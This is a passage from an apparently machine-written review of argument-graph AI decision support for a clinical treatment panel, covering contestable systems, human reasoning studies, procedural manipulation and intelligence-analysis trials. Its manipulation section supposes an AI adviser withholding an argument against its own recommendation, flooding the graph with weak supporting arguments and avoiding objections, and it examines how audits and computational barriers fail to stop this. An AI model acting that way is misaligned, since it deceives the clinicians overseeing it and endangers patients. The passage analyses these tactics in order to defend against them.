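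In one example, contesting a verdict corrected it. The system had wrongly labelled a claim false, largely because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, on the grounds that the argument was fallacious, changed the label to true. Freedman and colleagues left evaluation with human users to future work.

Such a correction affects only one case, so the same mistake can recur with the next patient. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system designed to make corrections carry over to later cases. ArgEval reads policy documents, lists the available options and builds a general argument graph for each. Every argument has a condition. For example, an argument against an option might apply only to patients who score below 50 for everyday functioning. For a new patient,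 a language model extracts the relevant facts from the case description, and the program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet. DF-QuAD then scores each option. If a clinician corrects the general graph, the correction applies to every later patient who meets the condition.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. They generated 360 short patient descriptions by combining values for age, a tumour marker, everyday functioning, tumour location and sex. ArgEval scored nine treatments for each patient. An algorithm labelled each of the 3,240 patient-treatment pairs as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist had advised on and reviewed.

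The 16 versions of ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the labels. The two language models they used matched 86% and 88% when asked for scores directly. Letting the model score the treatment itself was particularly harmful, unlike in the earlier system. In one pair of otherwise identical versions, it reduced the match from 69% to 44%. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment can deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for a particular patient.

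To test corrections, they took a version that matched 80% of the labels and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For the first, a high dose of radiotherapy, they adjusted the scores of the arguments for and against it. For the second, surgery, the graph already contained the right reasons against operating, but the language model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They clarified two descriptions that the model used when extracting facts. After these changes, the version matched 88% of the labels across all patients, about 250 more than before.

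This is the best evidence so far that a challenge to one recommendation can improve others. But the researchers made the corrections themselves, with the right answers available. The patients also differed in only a few respects, so one mistake probably recurred more often than it would in a real clinic. A clinician's mistaken correction would spread in the same way, so it is important to decide who may edit the shared graph.

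In a third system, *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a language model act as experts. They each propose an answer and then write arguments for and against the proposals. A coordinating model sets the base scores, and the solver ranks the answers. To find out which arguments mattered, the program removes each one in turn and recomputes the result. In the panel's example, with a base score of 0.5, removing the pharmacist's objection raises the score of "give X" from 0.5 to 0.6, while removing the only supporting argument lowers it to 0.1. The supporting argument therefore has the larger influence, and a panel with little time should check it first.

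ARGORA also includes an override, in which the coordinating model rereads the discussion without the solver's scores and makes its own judgement. If its answer differs from the solver's and its confidence is high enough, the program searches for a small change to the graph that would make that answer win. Jin and colleagues describe this as an external judgement, but it comes from the same model that set the base scores, and no person takes part in the override.

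With GPT-4o mini, ARGORA beat the best of four simpler methods on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one and scored slightly lower on two. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88% against 83%. On medical examination questions it scored 82%, about the same as a majority vote among three copies of the model. When the experts disagreed, the argument graph corrected more answers than it made wrong on six of the seven benchmarks.

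Jin and colleagues also gave ARGORA an invented report of a ransomware attack, in which they had planted inconsistencies. ARGORA classified the report as fabricated, while a single copy of the same model and two larger models classified it as real. The test used only this one report and no genuine ones, so it does not show how often ARGORA would classify a genuine report as fabricated.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

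All these systems can still give people a verdict to accept or reject. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the wrong kind of help. He compares two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces what the right decision is and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. On the treatment panel, the clinicians would name the drugs they had in mind, and the AI would set out the evidence on each instead of opening with X.

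Miller expects this to reduce over-reliance because people have no recommendation to fixate on. He recommends it for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But people may not use at work what they prefer in a lecture. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cautions that weighing evidence takes more effort, so decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

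*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with lay participants who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw that evidence without the prediction. The third saw evidence for and against each of the three price levels, but no prediction.

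To produce the evidence, the researchers divided the probability of a feature in one price class by its probability in the others. The logarithm of this ratio is the weight of evidence. If good construction is four times as likely among high-priced houses as among the rest, the weight is positive and the feature counts towards a high price.

Participants who saw evidence on all three prices made more accurate decisions than those who saw the prediction. They also relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but under-reliance increased slightly. Because they never saw a prediction, over-reliance in their case can only mean reaching the same wrong answer as the AI. The result supports Miller's proposal, but the participants worked alone on a task that needed no expertise, and they could not dispute the evidence.

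Two position papers from 2026 propose argument graphs to allow such disputes. Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument to link to its source text, so that a clinician can check whether the notes contain the claimed fact. They also point out that accuracy tests don't show whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than deciding without the AI, or whether people can find the mistakes.

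Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose that the solver rank all the options. In their illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways gets 0.31. Every argument here has the same base score, so a positive laboratory test starts with the same weight as a cough. In a realistic system, someone would need to set the base scores.

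Yin and colleagues say the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. A busy panel may not notice the difference, because the option at the top of a ranked list looks like a recommendation. They also want rankings to be robust, so that a small change in the evidence does not change the order of the options. They say it is unclear whether existing methods achieve this. Showing the arguments for each drug without a ranking would stay closer to Miller's idea.

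### What the solver leaves unchecked

Freedman and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful, which is true of the step from arguments to verdict because the verdict is calculated from the graph. A chatbot's written reasons may not be faithful in this way, since the chatbot might have given the same answer without them. But the graph does not show why the model wrote these arguments or why it scored one of them at 0.8. A model biased towards X for some irrelevant reason could produce plausible arguments for X and give them high scores, and clinicians would not discover the bias by checking the calculation.

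The solver also doesn't check whether the arguments are true. If the model invents a clinical trial and scores it at 0.8, the solver treats it the same as a real trial with that score. Links to source texts would help expose inventions, but they would not catch every error. In the thalamus case, the guidelines and the graph were both right, but the system still went wrong because the model misapplied them to the patient.

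Missing arguments are harder to notice. If the graph for X contains only the supporting argument, scored 0.8, "give X" gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Adding a contraindication scored 1 would lower it to 0.4. Both calculations are correct, and the panel can't tell from the 0.9 that a kidney test is missing. The design by Freedman and colleagues makes omissions likely, since the model writes at most one argument against each claim. A compulsory round of objections can help if the panel holds it before the solver runs.

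People may also need help to change a large graph. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each link a weight and each argument a score. Its algorithm starts from the strength that a user wants a claim to have and works out which weights to change. It worked well on artificial graphs. However, it would help a chair who just wants X as readily as a pharmacist who has seen the kidney test. Anyone who edits a graph should therefore have to give a reason for the change, as well as the result they want. So should anyone who adds arguments, since many weak ones can also move the verdict.

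### Whether people judge arguments as solvers do

A panel can check a solver's verdict only if its members have some sense of what the verdict should be. Rahwan and colleagues tested whether ordinary judgement follows Dung's rules. They approached 20 people in offices, malls and other public places in Dubai and showed them short chains of arguments. One chain began with the argument that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The second argument was that the battery works because someone changed it that day. The third was that nobody could have changed it because the garage was closed.

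Participants rated the first argument's conclusion on a scale from 1, certainly false, to 7, certainly true. Across six such chains, the average rating was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence. The ratings moved in the direction that Dung's theory predicts, but the defence did not fully restore the first argument's rating, whereas under the grounded semantics the argument would be accepted just as it was before the attack.

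In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study online with 130 participants, of whom 103 finished. The first argument's average rating was 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after it had been attacked and then defended. In a second experiment, participants saw all three arguments at once, and the rating was similar, at 5.12. In a third, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments. They gave higher ratings throughout, but the defence still did not fully restore the first argument's rating.

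Argument strengths can reproduce this pattern. If the three arguments have base scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, DF-QuAD lowers the first argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.32 when the second attacks it, then raises it to 0.66 when the third attacks the second. This match is not enough to conclude that DF-QuAD captures how people reason. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that participants may have understood the attacks differently from the researchers. Someone who believes that the battery is dead may therefore doubt that it is new, in which case the first two arguments attack each other. Participants may also have drawn on their own knowledge of cars.

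Experiments have given conflicting results about which of Dung's rules best fits people's judgments. In a second study with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues used an argument which assumed that an animal called Cody is a bird. Two other arguments attacked it, one saying that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat. The two attacking arguments contradict each other, so the grounded semantics accepts nothing. The preferred semantics still rejects the bird argument, because Cody is not a bird either way. Participants' ratings of the defended argument recovered as much as they did with a single defender, which favours the preferred semantics.

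Cramer and Guillaume later tested twelve more complicated graphs in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019). According to *SCF2* (2019), the grounded semantics and two newer rules, CF2 and SCF2, predicted people's judgements in that study better than the preferred semantics did. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) argues for adding support links and degrees of belief, and warns that the results of Rahwan and colleagues may not carry over to more complex settings. A hospital therefore cannot choose a semantics simply by asking which one matches human judgement.

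A mismatch doesn't prove the solver wrong either. As Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note, people reason poorly about probabilities, and nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. But a mismatch would still matter on the treatment panel, because the solver may restore X to full standing while the clinicians remain wary of it. Their wariness could lead them to reject good advice if the newer test is sound, but it would protect the patient if the test is unreliable.

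Rahwan and colleagues also suggest to designers of persuasive software that an artificial agent may do better to avoid topics that could raise an objection, since an objection does lasting damage even after someone has answered it. A panel that wants to catch errors therefore has a reason to make the AI list the objections it knows of, including those it can answer. If the AI left out the objection about the kidneys because a newer test answered it, the pharmacist would have no chance to ask whether that test was reliable.

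## What theory shows about manipulating the procedure

An AI can exploit a protocol without breaking its rules by avoiding awkward topics. A single participant can also withhold arguments, misstate their values or overwhelm the others with objections, and several participants can collude to fix the result. Whoever sets the rules can influence the result by choosing the order of the votes, how they are counted and when discussion ends. Researchers have studied these problems using game theory and voting theory, mostly in software agents or legislatures. Most of the problems have remedies, but each remedy has drawbacks.

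### Withholding an argument

Suppose the dispute about the patient's kidneys goes further than before.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | X works well against Y, so it will help this patient | |
| A3 | The patient's kidneys cannot clear X | A2 |
| A4 | A newer test shows healthy kidneys | A3 |
| A5 | The sample for the newer test came from another patient | A4 |
| A6 | The laboratory has confirmed that the sample was this patient's | A5 |

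Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, use a chain of four arguments, like A2 to A5, to show how a participant can gain by withholding an argument. Suppose the AI's goal is to get A2 accepted, and only it has access to the laboratory file that reveals the mix-up. The pharmacist raises A3 and the junior physician raises A4. If the AI discloses A5, it defeats A4, so A3 stands and the panel rejects X. If the AI withholds A5, A4 defeats A3 and the panel gives X.

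In their model, all participants submit their arguments at once, and a solver applies the grounded semantics. Each participant wants one particular argument accepted. If no participant holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks their own favourite, nobody can gain by withholding arguments. An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of arrows, such as the three-arrow path from A5 to A2. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, had already proved a similar result for participants who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. That result also holds only for graphs of a restricted shape.

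The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the AI also had a separate, sound answer to A3, it would win whether or not it disclosed A5. Still, the guarantee is of little use for oversight because it doesn't cover an AI that knows something against its own recommendation, which is when a panel most needs disclosure.

The theorem also assumes an outside verifier who can tell whether a participant had grounds for an argument and excludes anyone caught inventing one. A hospital could come close to this by checking each claim against the patient's notes, but someone would have to search the same records independently to find omissions, and both checks take staff time.

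Participants in a dispute may have good reason to withhold information, because the other side can use what they say. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) gives the example of a murder suspect whose identity card was found near the scene. The suspect says somebody had stolen the card, and later claims to have been at a facility at the time. The facility admits nobody without a card, so the alibi contradicts the story of the theft. The paper treats such secrecy as a normal part of adversarial argument, but a treatment panel should not, because its members are supposed to be on the same side.

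### Misreporting values

Some frameworks let people disagree about how much an argument matters. In value-based argumentation, each argument is linked to a value, and an attack fails for anyone who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. A2 is linked to effectiveness and A3 to safety. For a clinician who ranks effectiveness above safety, the kidney objection does not count against X, even if it is true.

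*Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) studies groups that combine their members' rankings of values, and how members can report a false ranking to get the decision they want. Suppose the senior physician sincerely puts effectiveness first and the pharmacist puts safety first. The junior physician also puts safety first but wants X for some other reason, and so reports putting effectiveness first. The panel then ranks effectiveness first by two votes to one and discards the kidney objection, although nobody has answered it.

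Lisowski considers one defence, a procedure in which a useful lie is too hard to compute. This offers little protection when there are few values. Two values have only two possible rankings, and ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer can search. A hospital could instead fix the ranking in advance, but whoever writes that policy then decides which objections count, and the panel can no longer treat an unusual patient differently.

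### Flooding the graph

When arguments have numerical strengths, a participant can win by adding many weak ones. Suppose the recommendation "give X" has a base score of 0.5 and one supporting argument of strength 0.8. DF-QuAD, the rule that most of the systems in the previous section use to combine strengths, gives the recommendation a starting score of 0.9. An opponent then adds objections, each with a strength of only 0.2.

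| Weak objections | Combined attack | Strength of "give X" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.605 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 0.505 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.484 |

If the panel accepts only recommendations that score above 0.5, the eighth objection causes it to reject this one, even though no single objection was at all persuasive. The formula counts every objection as a separate reason, even when all eight are rewordings of the same worry.

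An AI can do the same in favour of its own advice. Suppose the pharmacist's kidney objection has a strength of 0.9, which lowers "give X" to 0.45. Adding four supporting arguments of strength 0.2 raises the combined support from 0.8 to about 0.918 and the recommendation's score to 0.509, so it passes again. A language model can write four weak arguments in seconds. Adding weak arguments would fail only against an objection with a strength of 1, because the combined support could not exceed it.

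The panel could count only the strongest argument for and the strongest argument against. Eight weak objections would then count no more than one, but neither would eight independent warning signs. Merging duplicates is more accurate, but somebody has to decide which arguments are duplicates, and that person can merge two objections that really differ.

Limiting each participant to one argument per turn is simpler, but it can make the side with the better case lose. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, gives an example in which a player has already answered two objections and the opponent revives both with a single new argument. The player has a decisive answer to each objection but loses because the limit prevents them from presenting both answers at once.

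A flood of arguments also takes up the reader's time. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who can check only a few arguments. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 cases and an opposing economist can cite eight, but the politician does not know who has more. The politician asks each for four cases and checks them all, and an economist who submits a false one loses.

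Both economists can supply four cases, so the politician can't tell from the submissions alone who has more evidence. But the politician can first announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases, then decide for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the economist with less evidence wins only about 0.2% of the time. The politician reads at most eight cases.

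This method fixes the workload, but it rewards the side with more arguments. The pharmacist has one decisive test result, while the AI might cite dozens of studies in which X worked, so the method would nearly always favour X. It suits questions where the amount of evidence indicates the truth, but not cases like this one, which depends on a single contraindication.

### Collusion between participants

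A hospital might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the AI's recommendation, but this helps only if the devil's advocate tries to win. Maher describes a small game in which one player loses on purpose, and the chain from A2 to A6 has the same structure. The AI holds A2 and A4, and the devil's advocate holds A3, A5 and A6. They take turns. Each of the AI's moves must leave A2 accepted, and each of the devil's advocate's moves must leave it not accepted. A player who cannot do this loses.

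In honest play, the AI presents A2 and the devil's advocate replies with A3. The AI restores A2 with A4, and the devil's advocate defeats A4 with A5. The AI has no arguments left and loses.

To let the AI win, the devil's advocate only has to present A6 together with A3 in the first reply, where A6 looks like a harmless detail about the laboratory. The AI answers with A4 as before. The devil's advocate has only A5 left, which A6 has already defeated, so the AI wins. In the minutes, the devil's advocate looks like a critic who raised a serious objection and supplied extra information.

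Maher proposes that an auditor forbid moves that contain surplus arguments, meaning any the player could have omitted and still achieved the aim of that turn. A6 was surplus, so the auditor would catch this case. The rule doesn't reduce an honest player's chance of winning, because Maher proves that a move without the surplus is never worse. Requiring players to use as few arguments as possible would be unfair, because in one of Maher's examples a player who answers two arguments with a single reply loses, while one who answers them separately wins.

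However, the ban on surplus arguments would not stop the flood of weak objections. Seven objections together would have failed, so all eight were needed and none was surplus.

Some collusion would go undetected under any fair rule. A player may have two possible replies, where which one wins depends on arguments that only the opponent has. Deliberately choosing the losing reply then looks the same as bad luck. An auditor must also check that players did not give up while they still had a move. This requires seeing their private arguments, but no auditor can list all the arguments a language model could have produced.

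Perhaps the panel should not even want honest play in this sense. If all five arguments were presented, A6 would defeat A5, A4 would stand and the solver would accept A2. A devil's advocate who plays to win withholds A6, and the patient misses a suitable drug. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri note that normal play can give a different result from evaluating all the arguments. They are concerned with whether an agent serves its client, as a lawyer should. A hospital has a different aim, so it should require a devil's advocate to disclose evidence for the recommendation as well as against it.

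### Computational difficulty as a defence

Since audits cannot catch everything, this research also relies on making manipulation hard to compute, an idea from work on rigged elections. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues prove in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* that even choosing a move that works in the current turn is an NP-complete problem. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly as the problem grows.

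No simple rule of thumb solves the problem of choosing which arguments to present. In one example, a player wins by giving a single reason, but adding a second line of reasoning gives the opponent a premise for the counterargument. In another, the single reason fails and the player must use everything available.

*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) compares this difficulty with the difficulty of cheating. The results under the grounded semantics are as follows.

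| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a move that works this turn | NP-complete |
| Plan a whole game so that an agreed player wins | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Use secret knowledge of the opponent's arguments to win whatever they do | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that each of these classes is harder than the one above it. The second task is collusion and the third is espionage. Maher calls a game resistant to a form of cheating when exploiting that cheating is harder than finding an ordinary move. By this definition, games under the grounded semantics are resistant to both.

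The stable semantics selects sets whose arguments do not attack one another but attack every argument outside the set. It resists espionage, but it resists collusion only for some aims. It does not resist collusion to get an argument into every such set, because this is no harder than playing the game honestly with that aim. Maher's later paper shows that the ban on surplus arguments makes the stable semantics resistant for all the aims the paper considers.

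These worst-case results offer a real panel little protection. They describe how the work of manipulation grows as disputes become very large, but a treatment panel's disputes are small. A participant with ten arguments has 1,023 possible moves, and one with 20 has about a million. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues point out that checking a single move takes time proportional to its size in their logic, so an ordinary computer could try them all. Larger disputes may also be easy to manipulate if they lack the contrived structure that the proofs use. A move that improves the odds without guaranteeing a win may also be enough for a manipulator.

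A protocol that is hard to play well also hinders the clinicians more than the AI they are meant to oversee. A capable AI can search through thousands of possible replies during a meeting, while the clinicians have to find the best one in their heads.

The defence rests on two further assumptions that may fail with AI systems. One is that players keep their arguments private. If a hospital used copies of the same language model as adviser and devil's advocate, each copy might predict much of what the other would write. The other is that players fear punishment if they are caught cheating. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri say this depends on governance and on identifying players over time, both of which they leave aside. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for a language model, though its supplier could lose a contract. The results also cover only two players, whereas on a panel of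 three clinicians and an AI, alliances can shift during the discussion.

### Counting premises or conclusions

Whoever designs the protocol can change a decision without making any argument. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show this with three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The treatment panel can run into the same problem when everyone agrees that the patient should get X if, and only if, the patient has condition Y and the kidneys can clear the drug.

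| | Condition Y? | Kidneys can clear X? | Give X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Junior physician | No | Yes | No |
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the clinicians vote directly on drug X, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on the two premises and derive the decision from those results, both premises pass by two to one and the patient gets X. A chair who knows the clinicians' views can get either result by choosing whether they vote on the drug or on the premises.

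Here, voting on each premise overrules the only person who has seen the kidney test. But it could be the better method if the patient did have Y and the pharmacist's test was out of date. The two doubters would then each have been wrong about one premise, and their separate mistakes would have led the vote on the drug to the wrong decision.

With three premises, the two methods can conflict even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third doubts that they can bear the loss of pay. All three therefore oppose the purchase, even though a majority accepts each premise.

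List and Pettit prove that the problem is general. A method that accepts any combination of rational individual judgements, treats all members alike and treats every proposition in the same way cannot guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, be consistent and include everything that logically follows from them.

The difficulty remains when a group uses an argument graph. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) considers people who agree on the graph but vote on which arguments to accept. Suppose two clinicians reject A2, each because of a different objection. Majority voting can then dismiss both objections and still reject A2, leaving no accepted objection to justify the rejection.

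The obvious remedy is to choose the method before anyone knows how the votes will fall, but there is no agreement on which method to choose. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) quotes the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who saw "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases. Counting votes on the premises gives the panel a decision with reasons that people can challenge later, but it also gives members an incentive to vote falsely. The junior physician, who opposes X, could block it by voting that the kidneys cannot clear the drug, without believing this. Counting votes on the conclusion removes that incentive but leaves the panel without a consistent set of reasons for its decision, which makes the decision harder to contest.

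### The order of votes and the moment of closing

With more than two options, the order of the votes can also determine the result. Suppose the panel is choosing among drugs X, Z and W, with these preferences.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physician | X | Z | W |
| Junior physician | Z | W | X |
| Pharmacist | W | X | Z |

One majority of the panel prefers drug X to drug Z, another prefers Z to drug W, and a third prefers W to X. Under the amendment procedure, the panel votes on two drugs and then puts the winner against the third. If everyone votes sincerely, the drug that enters last always wins, so the chair can get X by starting with Z against W. If the clinicians look ahead and vote tactically, each order produces a different winner than it would under sincere voting, but the chair can still get any of the three drugs by choosing the right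 order.

Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, compare the amendment procedure with the successive procedure when voters look ahead in this way. Under the successive procedure, the group considers one option at a time and either adopts it or moves on. If one option beats every other in a direct vote, the order of the options makes no difference under either procedure. Otherwise, the successive procedure gives the chair at least as much choice of outcome as the amendment procedure, and sometimes more.

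They also examine whether a group should require more or fewer votes than a simple majority. A simple majority makes manipulation impossible in the widest range of cases, but when manipulation is possible, no single threshold always minimizes it.

The panel can therefore protect itself by first voting on every pair of drugs and adopting any drug that beats all the others. This takes three votes for three drugs and 45 for ten. If no drug beats all the others, the panel could choose the voting order at random. The chair would then not control the order, but the treatment would depend partly on chance.

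None of this matters when the panel only accepts or rejects X by simple majority, because two options cannot form a cycle. Whoever decides which drugs appear on the list then has the power. Barberà and Gerber keep the list fixed and leave manipulation of its contents to other work. An AI that drafts the list has this power even if it has no vote.

When the discussion ends can matter as much as the order. Each argument from A2 to A6 reverses the panel's position, so a chair who wants X can end the discussion after A2, A4 or A6, and one who opposes it can end it after A3 or A5. In the games that Maher studies, the discussion ends only when the player whose turn it is can no longer change the result. Under this rule the chair does not decide when to stop, but a language model can nearly always write another argument, so the panel would still need a deadline. Setting the deadline before the meeting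 limits the chair's discretion, but it gives an advantage to whoever argues last before it.

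## Experiments on structured reasoning without AI advice

A procedure can fail to improve decisions even when nobody manipulates it. Experiments on people who had no AI advice give some idea of what several structured procedures achieve by themselves. Much of this work concerns intelligence analysis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports of weapons in Iraq, US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. Like dialogue games, these techniques are meant to improve people's judgment by making them set out the evidence and face objections.

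### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
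3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Go along each row and rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (very inconsistent) to 2 (very consistent).
4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
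6. Check whether the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations to watch for.

Suppose the treatment panel uses ACH to decide whether the patient has condition Y or another condition, V.

| Evidence | Condition Y | Condition V |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2 | 0 |
| Rash | 2 | 0 |
| Swollen joints | 2 | 1 |
| Blood marker | 2 | 0 |
| Patient's age | −2 | −1 |
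| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks V first, although four of the five findings fit Y very well and almost nothing supports V. Heuer ignored positive ratings because he thought evidence could disprove a hypothesis but not confirm it, an idea he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. But Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A patient's unusual age seldom refutes a diagnosis in this way.

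Step 3 of ACH is also vague about which probability to rate. A clinician might call fever consistent with Y because most patients with Y have a fever, or neutral because most people with a fever do not have Y.

### Tests of ACH

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, in a trial that Karvetski and Mandel (2020) summarise in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. A randomly chosen half took an ACH course before the test and had to use the method. The rest took the course afterwards and could work as they liked.

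The analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They were told how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that a detained person with a known profile belonged to each tribe. The correct answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, calculated with Bayes' theorem on the assumption that the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

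| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each characteristic and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no sign that ACH helped, but with only 50 analysts it cannot establish that ACH did harm.

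The last row is more informative. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which characteristics mattered, but their final probabilities were no more accurate. Among analysts who didn't use it, those who judged usefulness well also tended to give better probabilities, while among ACH users there was almost no such relationship. The most likely cause is step 5, where analysts have to turn their ratings into a conclusion, though the researchers only speculated that this was the reason.

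ACH also has no step for base rates, which here are the tribes' shares of the population. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who studied the same analysts' written work, note that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when some hypotheses are much more likely than others from the start. The ACH group was less likely than the other group to use the base rates at all.

The two groups differed less than the design suggests. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80% of the analysts without ACH drew up a similar matrix on their own. Most of those with ACH broke the rule in step 5 by also counting supporting evidence. The trial therefore tested an instruction to use ACH, which analysts only partly followed, as they probably would at work.

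Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, because defenders of ACH could object that real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages. In each of six cases, participants had to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, in which one answer was labelled "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". Participants first stated the probabilities they attached to these labels. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers could measure only whether participants' judgements were consistent.

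ACH did not improve consistency on any measure. Each case had a mirror image in which the same evidence pointed the other way, so a participant's answers to the two should have mirrored each other. They were off by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to claims from informants they thought were right only half the time, although such claims should have counted for nothing. In the matrices, these claims had about 32% of the effect of claims that participants considered certain.

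Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the matrix by giving 161 students and staff at a British university a choice between two hypotheses, with 12 items of evidence already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each. They designed the task so that anyone who relied only on supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A. Among those who saw Heuer's layout, with hypotheses in columns, 62% chose A, compared with 67% of those who read the evidence as text. Only 39% chose A when the hypotheses were in rows, perhaps because people could then read across and consider one hypothesis at a time. The experiment did not test the rest of ACH, and it measured bias, not accuracy, but it suggests that the layout of the matrix can matter more than the philosophy behind the method.

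ACH may also address a problem that many professionals do not have. When Dhami and colleagues gave similar tasks to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66% weighed evidence for and against. They also describe an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students, in which training in ACH changed neither the evidence that students looked for nor how guilty they thought a suspect was. Only about a third of the trained students used the ACH matrix.

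For a panel with an AI adviser, another weakness may be more serious. Karvetski and Mandel report that in a separate experiment, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. The panel might make the same mistake by giving the patient's notes one row and the AI's summary of those notes another.

### Correcting and averaging estimates

The 2018 trial also tested two statistical remedies that don't require analysts to reason differently. One corrects probabilities that do not add up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the method subtracts five points from each. The other averages the corrected answers of several analysts.

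Correction alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came with groups of only two or three.

These gains are less impressive when compared with simple alternatives. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst after correction. Someone who just repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 9.5 points, about the same as all 50 analysts combined. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error by a similar amount, because such averages drift towards 25% each. However, averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts, so their answers did contain some knowledge that individual mistakes had obscured.

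Averaging cancels mistakes only to the extent that people make different ones. If all three clinicians see the AI's estimate first and move towards it, they will share its error, and averaging their answers will preserve it. The panel should therefore collect private estimates before its members see the AI's estimate.

### CREATE and BARD

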